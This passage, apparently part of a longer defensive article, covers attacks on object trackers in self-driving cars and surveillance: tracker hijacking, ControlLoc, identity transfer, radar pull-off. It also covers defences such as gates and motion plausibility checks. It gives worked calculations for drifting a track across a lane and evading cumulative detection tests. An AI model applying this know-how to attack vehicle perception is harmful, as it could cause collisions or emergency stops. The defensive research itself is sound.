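# Defending object tracking with motion plausibility and class consistency checks

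## How does an object tracker work, and how can it be deceived?

Multi-object tracking means following several objects through a sequence of images or other sensor readings without mixing them up. A self-driving car needs it because a single image shows where the other vehicles are but not where they are going. Surveillance systems use it to follow people across a camera's view, and some drones use it to follow their owners. The tracker outputs one track per object, containing the object's positions over time, an identity number, an estimated velocity and usually a class such as "car" or "person". Planning software extrapolates the tracks and chooses a path that avoids the objects.

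Anyone who can falsify the tracks can therefore influence the vehicle without altering its planning software. One family of defences checks the tracks for signs of falsification, such as a car that jumps sideways, a "person" moving at motorway speed, or a track with no corresponding object. How well these checks can work depends on how the tracker calculates its tracks, because the best-known attacks exploit those calculations.

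### From detections to tracks

Most trackers in vehicles use tracking-by-detection. A neural network, the detector, processes each frame separately and outputs detections, each of which is a box around one object with a class label and a confidence score. A separate program then links the boxes over time. Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016) published a very simple version of that program, SORT, in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*. *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods* (2025) still treats SORT as the foundation of the other trackers it reviews.

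Take one car driving ahead, for which the tracker already has a track. When a new frame arrives, the tracker first predicts where the car's box should be. It uses a Kalman filter, an estimator that predicts an object's next state and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. SORT's state consists of the box's centre, area and aspect ratio, plus a rate of change for everything except the aspect ratio, which SORT holds fixed. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough*, use a smaller state, with only the row and column of the centre and a velocity for each, and smooth the box's size separately, as the open-source driving platform Baidu Apollo does. The prediction step is

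$$\hat{x}_k^- = F\,\hat{x}_{k-1}, \qquad P_k^- = F\,P_{k-1}F^{T} + Q$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the estimated state. The matrix $F$ applies the constant-velocity assumption by adding velocity times elapsed time to each position and leaving the velocity unchanged. $P$ is the filter's running estimate of the uncertainty in $\hat{x}$, and $Q$ allows for accelerations that the assumption leaves out.

The tracker then decides which new detection belongs to which track, a step called association. SORT scores each pair of predicted and detected boxes by overlap, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Scores range from 0 for disjoint boxes to 1 for identical ones. Other trackers use a statistical distance, which measures the gap between prediction and detection relative to the spread the filter predicts. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then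 finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap or lowest total distance. SORT rejects any pair whose overlap falls below a set minimum, which limits matches to a region around the prediction, called a gate. SORT does not compare colours or textures within the gate, so it can match a track to a false box of roughly the right size and position.

If a detection matches, the filter corrects the track:

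$$K_k = P_k^- H^{T}\,(H P_k^- H^{T} + R)^{-1}$$

$$\hat{x}_k = \hat{x}_k^- + K_k\,(z_k - H\hat{x}_k^-), \qquad P_k = (I - K_k H)\,P_k^-$$

The measurement $z_k$ is the detected centre, and $H$ picks the position out of the state. The difference in the brackets, called the innovation, is how far the measurement lies from the prediction. The gain $K_k$ sets how much of the innovation goes into the new estimate. If the prediction is uncertain and the detector precise, the position gain is close to 1 and the track follows the detection. If the detector is noisy, the gain is small and the track stays near its prediction. Engineers set this balance through the measurement noise, $R$. Jia and colleagues write $R$ as a single number, cov, times the identity matrix, and give 0.01 to 10 as the usual range for cov.

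The gain also has entries for velocity. The detector does not measure velocity, so the filter infers it from the difference between the detected and predicted positions. If a car is detected to the left of its predicted position, it has probably been moving left faster than the filter estimated. With one frame as the unit of time and cov set to 1, the matrices that Jia and colleagues use give a gain that settles at 0.75 for position and 0.5 for velocity. A detection 20 pixels to the left of the prediction then moves the estimated position 15 pixels left and adds 10 pixels per frame of leftward velocity. When the detection is genuine, this correction helps the track follow a car that changes lane.

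Two counters determine when a track starts and ends. A new object gets a track only after the detector has found it in a certain number of frames (the hit count), which filters out stray false boxes. The tracker keeps a track without a matching detection for a certain number of frames (the reserved age), moving it at its last estimated velocity. Jia and colleagues adopt a recommended hit count of 0.2 seconds and reserved age of 2 seconds, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. In the original version of SORT, Bewley and colleagues set the reserved age to only one frame, partly because they found constant velocity "a poor predictor of the true dynamics".

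Some trackers are end-to-end, which *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) defines as having detection and association trained jointly. It names poor detection as the main weakness of MOTR, a well-known end-to-end tracker. According to *Beyond the Survey* (2026), better detectors still improve tracking in both end-to-end and tracking-by-detection systems. End-to-end trackers can also be attacked, and *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) presents attacks on those that carry object states forward inside the network. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) note in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* that tracking-by-detection remains more common in autonomous systems.

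### Why brief detector errors have little effect

Suppose a printed patch on the car's rear makes the detector miss the car in one frame. No detection matches the track, so the filter skips the correction and keeps the predicted position. In the next frame, the detector finds the car again, and the new detection overlaps the prediction and joins the same track. The planning software therefore receives an unbroken track. The opposite error, a phantom box that lasts for a frame or two, never reaches the hit count.

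Jia and colleagues point out that with a reserved age of 60 frames, an attack that only erases detections has to erase the car in 60 consecutive frames, since a single correct detection can restart the count. They express this as a success rate above 59/60, or about 98%. They knew of no attack on detectors that came close, and the best road tests they cite reached roughly 70%. If anything, the 98% figure understates the difficulty. If failures were independent from frame to frame, a patch that worked on 98.3% of frames would erase the car throughout a given run of 60 only about 36% of the time.

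The 98% figure depends on the reserved age, though later papers often repeat it as a property of tracking in general. Jia and colleagues also tested a reserved age of 5 frames and a hit count of 2, and noted that deployed systems usually use smaller values than recommended. At that setting, an attack that erases detections must succeed for five frames in a row. A long reserved age also has a drawback, because a tracker that keeps tracks for two seconds without detections will keep wrong ones for that long too.

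### Tracker hijacking

The main attack of Jia and colleagues exploits this weakness. Their patch must remove the car's true detection and, in the same frame, produce a false one of similar shape, shifted slightly in a direction the attacker chooses. The tracker matches the false box to the car's track because it is plausible and close to the predicted position. It then corrects the track towards the box, which changes the estimated velocity as well as the position.

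The attack searches for the largest shift at which the false box still matches the car's track. The box must also overlap the patch, since a patch affects the detector most strongly nearby. A second optimisation then adjusts the patch's pixels until the detector drops the true box and outputs the false one. The attack needs to fabricate a box only in the first attacked frame. Once the track has its false velocity, the attack only has to suppress the true detection.

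Suppose the tracker uses the gains worked out above, the car is 100 pixels wide and stays still in the image, and each false box lies 20 pixels to the left of the current prediction. After one attacked frame, the next prediction is 25 pixels off and still overlaps the real car by 0.6, which is probably enough for the tracker to match the car to its track again. After two frames, the error is 60 pixels and the overlap is 0.25. After three, the error is 105 pixels and the predicted box no longer overlaps the car.

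When the patch stops working, the detector reports the car correctly again, but the tracker does not recover immediately. The old track finds no match and keeps moving at the false velocity until its reserved age runs out, up to two seconds later. The tracker treats the real car as a new object and gives it no track until it reaches the hit count, 0.2 seconds later. If the target was parked at the roadside, the vehicle carrying the camera (the ego vehicle) registers a car cutting in and may brake hard. If the target was driving ahead, it appears to leave the lane. The false track can last about ten times as long as the gap in tracking the real car, so the two versions of the attack are not equally dangerous. A missing lead car is tracked again after 0.2 seconds, or about six metres of travel at 108 km/h, unless the attacker continues the attack.

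For the evaluation Jia and colleagues drew 100 random clips from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset and picked 20 by hand, ten with a parked car to move into the ego vehicle's path and ten with a moving vehicle to move out of it. The detector was YOLOv3, a popular real-time network. They counted an attack as successful if, once it had stopped, the target's detection no longer matched any existing track. These are the main results, all from 2020:

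- Hijacking took two to three consecutive fooled frames on average, whatever the hit count and reserved age.
- With three fooled frames it succeeded almost every time. An attack that only erased detections reached at most about 25% before the reserved age ran out, and then only because the ego vehicle sometimes turned while the target was missing, so that the prediction ended up in the wrong place.
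- A single fooled frame was enough in 50% of cases with cov at 0.1, and in 30% with cov at 0.01.

The last pair of numbers is a little odd, because the larger cov goes with more successes, while Jia and colleagues say in their appendix that a larger cov makes the track less responsive and hijacking slightly harder. Direction also mattered. Moving a parked car into the path took fewer frames, because a parked car already drifts away relative to the ego vehicle and the false velocity conflicts more sharply with that drift.

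The near-100% figure applies only when the patch fools the detector in each of the three frames, and it comes entirely from digital tests on recorded video. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) re-ran the method against Apollo's tracker, where it succeeded in 24.8% of cases on three detectors and 8.3% on a fourth. *ControlLoc*'s own patch reached 77.5% on a real car, so the tracker's weakness is real, but the 2020 patch was an unreliable way to exploit it. The weakness is specific to trackers that estimate velocity and keep unmatched tracks. *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) points out that it does not apply to Siamese trackers, which find an object again by its image features, and presents a separate projector attack for those.

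### Other ways to falsify a track

Hijacking is one of several outcomes an attacker may want, and a check that catches one kind of attack can be useless against another. The table sorts attacks by the error they cause in the tracker's output. It largely follows the classification in *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), with identity transfer added from Wang and colleagues.

| Kind of attack | What the tracker reports | Possible consequence |
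|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, move-in | An object beside the path moves into it | Emergency stop; false alarm from a security camera |
| Hijacking, move-out | An object in the path moves out of it | Collision; unnoticed intruder |
| Misclassification | A real object has the wrong class | A car brakes on a motorway for a "person" that is another car |
| Object creation | A track exists with no object behind it | Needless stop |
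| Object removal or track suppression | A real object has no track | Collision; unnoticed intruder |
| Identity transfer | One real object takes over another's identity number | A camera follows the wrong suspect |

Removal and suppression leave the same gap in different ways. Removal acts on the detector and has to last longer than the reserved age. Suppression acts on the tracker, for instance by disrupting a Siamese tracker's search area until it finds nothing. The detector may still report the object, so a system that compares the detector's output with the tracker's can detect the disagreement. Misclassification can leave the track's position and speed correct and make only the label wrong, so a speed check can't detect it unless the check takes the label into account.

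Identity transfer is a difficult case because it needs no false detection. Before time $\tau$, the attacker $a$ and the target $b$ each have their own identity number. From $\tau$ onwards, the tracker assigns $a$'s old number to $b$ and a different number to $a$. Wang and colleagues achieve this by movement alone. Near the target, the attacker speeds up or slows down so that the constant-velocity prediction for $a$ lands on $b$. In simulation, their optimised trajectories succeeded every time against SORT and in up to 93% of cases against five newer trackers. When people walked or drove simplified manoeuvres in the real world, the success rate was up to 45%. The camera image is genuine throughout, and a walker or driver can physically perform the manoeuvres. Earlier "identity switching" attacks tampered with the target's detections to give it a new number, whereas identity transfer gives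 it the attacker's number and history.

### Attackers and measures

A physical attacker changes the scene, for example by putting a sticker on a sign, mounting a monitor on the back of a car or projecting an image. A digital attacker changes the pixels after the camera has recorded them. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues) adds a domain between these two, in which the attacker disturbs the sensor itself, for example by shining light into the lens or aiming sound at the camera's stabiliser. The paper leaves digital attacks out of its threat model, on the grounds that someone with that much access could rewrite the vehicle's decisions directly. Digital tests are still useful for evaluating a defence, because the attacker doesn't have to deal with glare, distance or printing errors, but for the same reason they are weaker evidence that an attack would work in the physical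 world.

Attackers also differ in what they know. An unaware attacker tries only to fool the detector or the tracker. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, often down to its parameters, and also optimises the attack to evade it. Results against unaware attackers are weak evidence of how a defence will perform against adaptive ones, so the two need separate figures.

Two rates describe how a defence performs. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and is unrelated to the object detector's boxes. The false positive rate is the share of unattacked cases that raise an alarm. Interpreting either rate requires knowing the unit counted, which may be a frame, a track, a video clip or a whole drive. At 30 frames per second, a false positive rate of 1% per frame means about 18 false alarms a minute for a single tracked car. A rate of 1% per track means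 one false alarm for every hundred objects tracked.

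## How far can false detections shift a track that accepts only nearby ones?

Tightening a tracker's gate, which limits how far a detection may lie from the predicted position, protects against hijacking less than one might expect. The prediction moves with the track, so an attacker can use false detections close to it to shift the track slightly in each frame. With ordinary filter settings, a track can drift across a traffic lane in 0.9 seconds without any false detection coming near the edge of the gate.

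### Setting the size of a gate

Trackers that work in metres often use a statistical gate instead of SORT's minimum overlap. Let $\nu_k = z_k - H\hat{x}_k^-$ be the innovation and $S_k = HP_k^-H^T + R$ its expected covariance, which combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the detector. The squared Mahalanobis distance

$$d_k^2 = \nu_k^T S_k^{-1}\nu_k$$

expresses the innovation relative to that expected spread, and the tracker accepts a detection only if $d_k^2$ is below a threshold. If the filter's model is correct and the errors are Gaussian, $d_k^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per measured coordinate. For two coordinates, 99% of genuine detections fall below 9.21.

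Suppose a tracker measures a car's position along and across the road, and the innovation has a standard deviation of 0.5 m on each axis. The 99% gate is a circle of radius $0.5\sqrt{9.21}$, or about 1.5 m. At 10 frames per second, this gate rejects a genuine detection about once every ten seconds per tracked car. This does little harm, since the next detection usually falls inside.

The gate widens when detections are missing. Without a correction, the uncertainty in the velocity feeds into the position at every prediction. With one frame as the unit of time, the position variance grows as

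$$P_{pp} \leftarrow P_{pp} + 2P_{pv} + P_{vv} + Q_{pp}$$

where $P_{vv}$ is the velocity variance, $P_{pv}$ the covariance of position and velocity, and $Q_{pp}$ the process noise on position. Take a filter whose gain settles at 0.5 for position and 0.1 for velocity. (Variances of 0.125 m² for the detector and 0.025 and 0.0025 per frame for position and velocity noise produce these gains and the 0.5 m spread.) Its gate grows from 1.5 m to 1.8 m after one missed detection, 2.4 m after three and 3.6 m after six.

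An attacker who hides the car for those six frames can therefore place a single false detection 3.5 m to the side, a full lane width, and the tracker will accept it. The filter's gain has also grown, because its prediction has become less certain. That one detection moves the estimated position by 3.2 m and adds a sideways velocity of 3.9 m/s.

### Drift inside the gate

The attacker doesn't need the wider gate. Suppose that in every frame the true detection is missing and a false one lies a distance $v$ to the left of the current prediction. Each correction moves the estimated position left by $av$, where $a$ is the position gain, and adds $bv$ per frame to the leftward velocity, where $b$ is the velocity gain. After $k$ false detections the velocity error is $kbv$, and the next prediction carries it into the position. After $n$ false detections the total shift is

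$$s_n = n\,a\,v + b\,v\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The first term is the sum of the direct position corrections. The second comes from the false velocity and grows with the square of the number of frames.

With $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.1$ and $v = 0.5$ m, the shift is 3.4 m after eight frames and 4.05 m after nine, so the track crosses a 3.5 m lane in 0.9 seconds. By then it also has a false sideways velocity of 4.5 m/s, which it keeps after the attack stops. Every false detection has $d^2 = 1$, far below the threshold of 9.21.

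The assumption that the true detection is missing matters mainly at the start. After two false detections, the track's predicted position is 0.65 m from the real car but only 0.5 m from the third false detection. A tracker that matches each track to the nearest detection will therefore choose the false one, even if the detector reports both. In this idealised case without measurement noise, the attacker has to suppress the true detection in only two frames.

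### ControlLoc: the same weakness on a real car

ControlLoc, the patch attack by Ma and colleagues, shifts the false box as far as the tracker's overlap threshold permits. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector but only needs to know when the tracker accepts a match. In the version published in 2025, a 32-inch monitor on the back of a car plays an advertisement in which one altered frame shifts the car's detected box and three others hide the car.

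On recorded driving video, the attack succeeded in 98.1% of cases across four detectors, four trackers and two datasets, after an average of 2.8 fooled frames. Ma and colleagues used the same definition of success as Jia and colleagues. The choice of tracker made little difference, and even the best one, Baidu Apollo's, failed in 96.9% of cases. *Towards the Practicality of the Adversarial Attack on Object Tracking* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had reported 85% success with two fooled frames, though on only ten video clips.

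The road tests covered 72 combinations of viewing angle, light and background, with five clips for each. The average success rate was 79%, against 0% for the patch method of Jia and colleagues under the same conditions. The attack worked best in cloudy weather, at 87%. Sunlight made the monitor look dim and reduced the rate to 77%, while glare at night reduced it to 73%. Moving a parked car's track into the path worked more often than moving a car's track out of it, at 87.0% against 70.5%.

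These rates count lost matches, which do not always lead to a dangerous manoeuvre. To estimate the effect on driving, Ma and colleagues fed the track displacements from the road tests into Apollo in a simulator. Their abstract gives a collision rate of 72.5% and an emergency-stop rate of 96.3%, but their results section gives 72.1% and 82.9%, so the emergency-stop rate is uncertain by more than ten percentage points. The outcome also depended on the vehicle's speed. A slow vehicle may not reach the obstacle before the false track expires, and a fast one may pass the parked car before that car's false track has moved far enough to trigger braking.

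### What a tighter gate costs

The drift formula also shows how much a tighter gate would help. The values in the table are for the same filter and an attacker who places every false detection at the edge of the gate.

| Genuine detections inside the gate | Threshold for $d^2$ | Gate radius | Frames needed to cross 3.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.21 | 1.5 m | 4 |
| 95% | 5.99 | 1.2 m | 5 |
| 90% | 4.61 | 1.1 m | 5 |
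| 50% | 1.39 | 0.6 m | 8 |
| 39% | 1.00 | 0.5 m | 9 |

Tightening the gate from 99% to 90% forces the attacker to use one more frame, but it also makes the tracker reject ten times as many genuine detections. Even a gate that rejects half of all genuine detections only delays the crossing to 0.8 seconds.

The losses are worse when a real object brakes or swerves. A constant-velocity filter lags behind an accelerating car until the innovations are large enough to change the velocity estimate as fast as the car's velocity is changing. For acceleration $A$ per frame squared, the innovation settles at $A/b$. A car making an emergency stop at 8 m/s² slows by 0.08 m per frame in each frame, so its detections settle an average of 0.8 m behind the predictions. The 99% gate then rejects about 11% of genuine detections, and the 90% gate rejects about 40%.

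With the 90% gate, one rejection tends to cause another because the filter misses a correction. The next detection lies about 1.28 m from the prediction, but the gate has widened only to 1.25 m. After a second rejection, the detection is about 1.84 m away and the gate is 1.46 m. The tracker is now likely to lose a car that is braking hard ahead, which is when the track matters most. The 99% gate usually recovers because it widens to 1.8 m after the first rejection and 2.1 m after the second.

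Limiting how far the gate can grow would block the single large jump after a period of missing detections, but it can also make the tracker reject real detections. Suppose a lorry hides a car for ten frames while the car brakes at 5 m/s², so that the car reappears about 3 m short of its predicted position. An unrestricted gate would have grown to 5.4 m and would accept the detection, but a gate capped at 2 m would reject it, and the tracker would start a new track with no history.

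Ma and colleagues suggest managing unmatched tracks more strictly, for instance by giving each track a confidence score. This could help a tracker delete hijacked tracks sooner, but they did not test it, and they acknowledge that errors in normal driving remain an open problem.

### Limiting or weighting the corrections

A tracker can also accept a detection but limit its influence by treating any innovation larger than $c$ as if it were $c$. An attacker who places false detections at the edge of the 99% gate then needs nine frames to cross the lane with $c = 0.5$ m and 13 with $c = 0.25$ m, compared with four without the limit.

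The limit also applies to how the filter follows real cars, because the velocity estimate can change by at most $bc$ per frame. At 10 frames per second, $c = 0.5$ m lets the filter follow accelerations up to 5 m/s², and $c = 0.25$ m only up to 2.5 m/s². If the filter can keep up with emergency braking, false detections can pull the track away at the same acceleration. Clipping does help against isolated large errors, and a designer could set a lower limit across the road than along it, because cars brake harder than they normally accelerate sideways.

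Other filters give less weight to more suspicious detections. StrongSORT, for example, adjusts the assumed measurement noise according to the detector's confidence score, so uncertain detections have less influence. Ma and colleagues credit this mechanism with making StrongSORT somewhat more robust than two of the other trackers, but the evidence is thin. ControlLoc succeeded against StrongSORT in 97.5% of cases and needed about 2.5 frames, fewer than against any other tracker tested. The patch is also optimised to give the false box a high confidence score, which defeats the purpose of the weighting.

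Changing the assumed noise for all detections did not stop the attack either. Ma and colleagues varied Apollo's setting for this noise, cov, from 0.1 to 10, and ControlLoc's average success rate was 99.4% on three detectors and 90% on the fourth.

### Adding up the innovations

A gate looks at one frame at a time, but a steady drift leaves a pattern over several frames. Genuine innovations scatter around zero, and those in the example all point the same way. A cumulative innovation test averages the last $n$ innovations on one axis. If they are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$, their mean has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so a constant offset $v$ lies

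$$z_n = \frac{v\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

standard deviations from zero. With $v = \sigma = 0.5$ m, this reaches three after nine frames. If three is the alarm threshold, the alarm comes just as the track crosses the lane.

The calculation has to keep the direction of the innovations. A test that only adds up the squared distances $d^2$ would miss this attack. Genuine detections on two axes have an average $d^2$ of 2, while the false detections have a $d^2$ of 1, so the attacked track would appear to fit better than a normal one.

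An attacker can also evade the signed test by shifting the track more slowly. The next table uses the same filter and an alarm threshold of three standard deviations.

| Offset of each false detection | Frames needed to cross 3.5 m | Frames until the alarm | Shift at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 4 | 1 | 0.75 m |
| 1.0 m | 5 | 3 | 1.8 m |
| 0.5 m | 9 | 9 | 4.05 m |
| 0.25 m | 13 | 36 | 20 m |

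The test catches fast attacks well before the track leaves the lane. If the attacker halves the offset from 0.5 m to 0.25 m, however, the track leaves the lane after 1.3 seconds, and the alarm comes only after 3.6 seconds. Once the false velocity builds up, the shift grows with the square of time, while the statistical evidence grows only with the square root of time.

A common variant, the cumulative sum test, subtracts a fixed allowance from each innovation before adding it to the total, and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. The test detects some offsets sooner, but an attacker who keeps every offset at or below the allowance never triggers the alarm.

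False alarms limit how sensitive either test can be. A car braking at 5 m/s² produces the same steady 0.5 m innovation as the attack, but along the road rather than across it, so a test on that axis would raise an alarm during many hard stops. False alarms are easier to avoid in a sideways test, because a real lane change involves acceleration in one direction and then the other, and the innovations partly cancel. The example attack implies a steady sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², which an acceleration limit might flag, but the 0.25 m version implies only half that.

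### The radar precedent

Radar engineers faced the same problem decades before camera patches existed. A tracking radar accepts echoes only within a short interval around the expected arrival time, which corresponds to a window of distances called the range gate. In range-gate pull-off, the tracked aircraft records the radar pulse and sends it back with a delay, so the copy looks like an echo from a more distant aircraft. The aircraft then increases the delay, which draws the range gate away until the true echo arrives outside it. The radar stops detecting the real aircraft, so the attacker doesn't need a separate way to hide it.

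*Benchmark Problem for Radar Resource Allocation and Tracking Maneuvering Targets* (Blair and Watson, 1996) includes this attack in a simulated test for radar trackers. The false target separates from the aircraft with linear or quadratic motion, much like the two terms in the drift formula. The aircraft can turn at up to 7 g, and a second aircraft jams the radar with noise. A track counts as lost when its error exceeds one beamwidth in angle or 1.5 range gates (about 2.4 km). Trackers may lose at most 4% of tracks, and the best tracker within that limit is the one that uses the least radar energy and time. Blair, Watson and colleagues published the test in a journal in 1998 as *Benchmark for radar allocation and tracking in ECM* (electronic countermeasures).

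*IMMPDAF for radar management and tracking benchmark with ECM* (Kirubarajan, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 1998) combines an interacting multiple model estimator with probabilistic data association. The estimator runs several motion models at once, for example one for steady flight and one for turns, and weights them by how well each predicts the measurements. The tracker can then use a small gate in steady flight and a larger one during a turn. Probabilistic data association corrects the track with a weighted average of all detections in the gate, and allows for the possibility that none of them is genuine.

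Their complete system, which also included specific measures against pull-off and jamming, kept losses below 4% while looking at the target only about every 2.5 seconds. Blair and Watson had earlier reported intervals of about 2 seconds for a tracker of this type and about 1 second for an adaptive Kalman filter, which also used about 30% more energy. A tracker can therefore withstand pull-off in the simulation without looking at the target very often. However, the benchmark fixes the timing of each attack in advance, so it does not test a tracker against an opponent who adjusts the pull-off in response.

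Weighted association helps most while the detector still reports the real object. In the lane example, suppose the detector reports the real car at the predicted position and a false one 0.5 m to the left. Weighting the two detections by their likelihoods gives a combined innovation of about 0.19 m, so the first false detection shifts the track less than half as far as it would alone. If the patch removes the true detection, as ControlLoc does, almost all the weight goes to the false one.

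Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps several complete explanations for a number of frames before choosing between them. One could be that the detector missed the car and the new box is false. If the real car reappears where that explanation predicts, the tracker can return to it. Keeping several explanations requires more computation. In an earlier version of the radar benchmark, Blair and Watson found this approach roughly comparable to the interacting multiple model algorithm but 10 to 100 times more computationally demanding, though faults in the simulation prevented a numerical comparison. *Implementation and analysis of the decomposition-fusion ECCM technique* (2000) later added a specific defence against pull-off to a multiple-target tracker and tested it on the benchmark.

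### When every detection is genuine

AdvTraj, the identity-transfer attack by Wang and colleagues, gets around all of these limits because it needs no false detection. Since most trackers minimise the total distance over all matches, identity transfer becomes possible when

$$d(a, T_b) + d(b, T_a) < d(a, T_a) + d(b, T_b)$$

where $d(a, T_b)$ is the distance between the attacker's detection and the target's predicted position, and the other terms follow the same pattern.

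Suppose two people walk in a line and the tracker picks the matches with the smallest sum of squared distances. The target is at 10.0 m, exactly as predicted. The attacker approached quickly from behind and then slowed sharply, so the filter predicts 10.1 m but the attacker is at 9.8 m. The correct matches give a sum of $0.3^2 + 0^2 = 0.09$ and the swapped ones give $0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.05$, so the tracker swaps them. The swap also reduces the largest innovation from 0.3 m to 0.2 m. A tighter gate could therefore make things worse by rejecting the attacker's correct match while allowing the swapped ones.

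In Wang and colleagues' real-world tests, people used one of two manoeuvres without seeing the tracker's output. Either someone behind the target caught up and then stopped, or someone ahead waited for the target to pass and then sped up. The table gives the range of success rates across three pedestrian scenarios, one with a surveillance camera and two with a camera on a vehicle.

| Tracker | Compares appearance | Simulation, identical appearance | Real walkers, similar clothes | Real walkers, black and white clothes | Same clothes contrast, no attack |
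|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | No | 100% | 30–37.5% | 25–37.5% | 6–16% |
| ByteTrack | No | 45–89% | 20–40% | 20–32.5% | 5–16% |
| OC-SORT | No | 69–92% | 27.5–40% | 30–40% | 5–12% |
| Deep OC-SORT | Yes | 74–93% | 30–45% | 20–32.5% | 8–10% |
| BoT-SORT | Yes | 74–79% | 6.5–37.5% | 0–17.5% | 0–2% |
| StrongSORT | Yes | 77–85% | 0–15% | 0% | 0% |

The last column matters because trackers sometimes confuse people whose paths cross even without an attack. Depending on the scenario, this ordinary confusion could account for roughly a quarter to a half of the attack's real-world success rate against SORT. The attack still clearly raises the rate of confusion for most trackers.

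Appearance cues help when the two people look different, though Deep OC-SORT, which uses them, remained vulnerable. How the tracker combines appearance with motion also matters. DeepSORT uses motion only to filter out unlikely matches, then chooses among the rest by appearance. It transferred identities in 22.5–30% of real-world cases without an attack, even when the people wore distinct clothes, and in 50–75% under attack. When two people overlap in the image, each box contains part of the other person, so the appearance features become unreliable just when the tracker has to tell the two apart. Appearance also gives little protection against ControlLoc, because the shifted box still contains much of the real car.

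StrongSORT is less resistant than its 0% suggests. In the surveillance tests, it never transferred the attacker's identity to the target, but it gave the attacker a new identity in 60% of attempts. BoT-SORT gave the attacker a new identity in 80%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the large gap between the attacker's actual position and the straight-line prediction. A new identity is enough for an attacker who only wants to escape tracking, and an innocent person who stops suddenly might also be given one.

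In simulation, optimised vehicle paths also transferred identities in 40–83% of cases, depending on the tracker. In a car park, human drivers succeeded in up to 66.6% of attempts against OC-SORT and in none against StrongSORT, but these figures are based on only 15 attempts.

In a separate simulation, Apollo drove towards two pedestrians walking along the pavement. One caught up with the other and stopped, and the tracker attached the first person's history to the second. Both people had walked in straight lines, but the combined history seemed to bend towards the road. Apollo therefore predicted that the second pedestrian would step in front of the car, and it braked hard.

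Wang and colleagues suggest motion models that can follow more varied movement, or filter settings adapted to adversarial paths. They warn that such settings could cause more identity switches in normal use, because designers tune trackers to how people and vehicles usually move.

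## Which movements rule out a real road user?

A motion plausibility check tests whether a real road user could have moved as the track did, while a gate tests only whether a detection is close to the position the filter predicted. The check's limits come from physics or normal traffic, so an attacker can't change them by shifting the track. They easily stop large jumps but do much less against a slow drift, because real cars can swerve and brake hard and position noise hides moderate accelerations.

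### Where the limits come from

Some of the most explicit limits come from communication between vehicles. Equipped vehicles regularly broadcast their position, speed and type, and receivers check the messages for signs of falsification. The European standards body ETSI lists dozens of possible checks in *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), and gives thresholds for some of them in the accompanying documentation, with an explanation of each one.

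| Quantity | Limit | ETSI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a passenger car | 140 m/s (504 km/h) | The fastest car in the world stays below 500 km/h |
| Speed of a motorcycle, bus, lorry or trailer | 85 m/s (306 km/h) | Most popular cars stay below 300 km/h |
| Speed of a pedestrian, cyclist, moped, tram or unknown type | 30 m/s (108 km/h) | Speed limits off the motorway are usually well below 100 km/h |
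| Speed in reverse | 30 m/s | A car reaches this after reversing for 50 m at 9 m/s² |
| Acceleration along the road | 9 m/s² | Tyres can't grip harder than this |

These limits are very loose. A car that an attacker relabels as a pedestrian can drive at 100 km/h without breaking the limit for pedestrians. ETSI also applies the speed limits to the distance between two consecutive reported positions, which allows a car to jump 14 m between messages sent 0.1 seconds apart. Tighter limits require knowledge of how each class normally moves, which the learned checks in the next section are meant to provide.

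The acceleration limit has the firmest basis. A tyre can push a car with at most the friction coefficient $\mu$ times the car's weight, so the acceleration can't exceed $\mu g$. ETSI uses $\mu = 0.9$ for rubber on asphalt, which gives 8.8 m/s². Braking and turning share this grip:

$$\sqrt{a_{\text{along}}^2 + a_{\text{across}}^2} \le \mu g$$

A car that brakes at 8 m/s² therefore has only about 3.7 m/s² left for turning.

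The bicycle model, which replaces each pair of wheels with a single wheel and ignores sideways slip, adds a limit on the turning rate. For speed $v$, steering angle $\delta$ and distance $L$ between the axles, the turning rate is $\omega = v\tan\delta/L$, and the sideways acceleration is $v\omega$. Together with the friction limit, this gives

$$|\omega| \le \min\left(\frac{v\tan\delta_{\max}}{L},\ \frac{\mu g}{v}\right)$$

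For a car with 2.7 m between the axles and a maximum steering angle of 35°, steering limits the turn rate below about 21 km/h, and friction limits it above that speed. At 108 km/h, the car can turn by at most 17° per second.

The same model implies that a car can't move sideways without also moving forwards or backwards. This helps against the attack that moves a parked car's track into the road, because the track gains sideways speed while the car still faces along the kerb. ETSI's list includes the corresponding check, which compares each change of position with the reported heading. For a camera or laser scanner, the check needs a detector that estimates which way the car faces, because a plain image box doesn't include this. Pedestrians can step sideways, so the rule doesn't apply to them.

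### Removing the ego vehicle's motion

Sensors on a vehicle measure positions relative to that vehicle. If the vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², every parked car ahead appears to accelerate at 8 m/s². If it turns at 0.3 radians per second, a parked car 40 m ahead appears to slide sideways at 12 m/s. A check that ignored the vehicle's own motion would raise false alarms at every junction.

The tracker therefore has to convert each relative position $x_{\text{rel}}$ into a position on the ground before it applies any limit:

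$$x_{\text{ground}} = R(\theta)\,x_{\text{rel}} + t$$

Here $t$ is the ego vehicle's position, $\theta$ its heading and $R(\theta)$ the corresponding rotation. Errors in these estimates add to the detector's errors. A heading error of 0.1° shifts an object 50 m away by about 9 cm. Unlike a false detection, a heading error rotates all the objects in view together, so a check can recognise it by comparing several parked cars.

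A tracker that works in pixels can apply a limit in m/s² only if it also estimates distance, because the same sideways movement covers more pixels when a car is near than when it is far away.

### A sideways limit against the nine-frame drift

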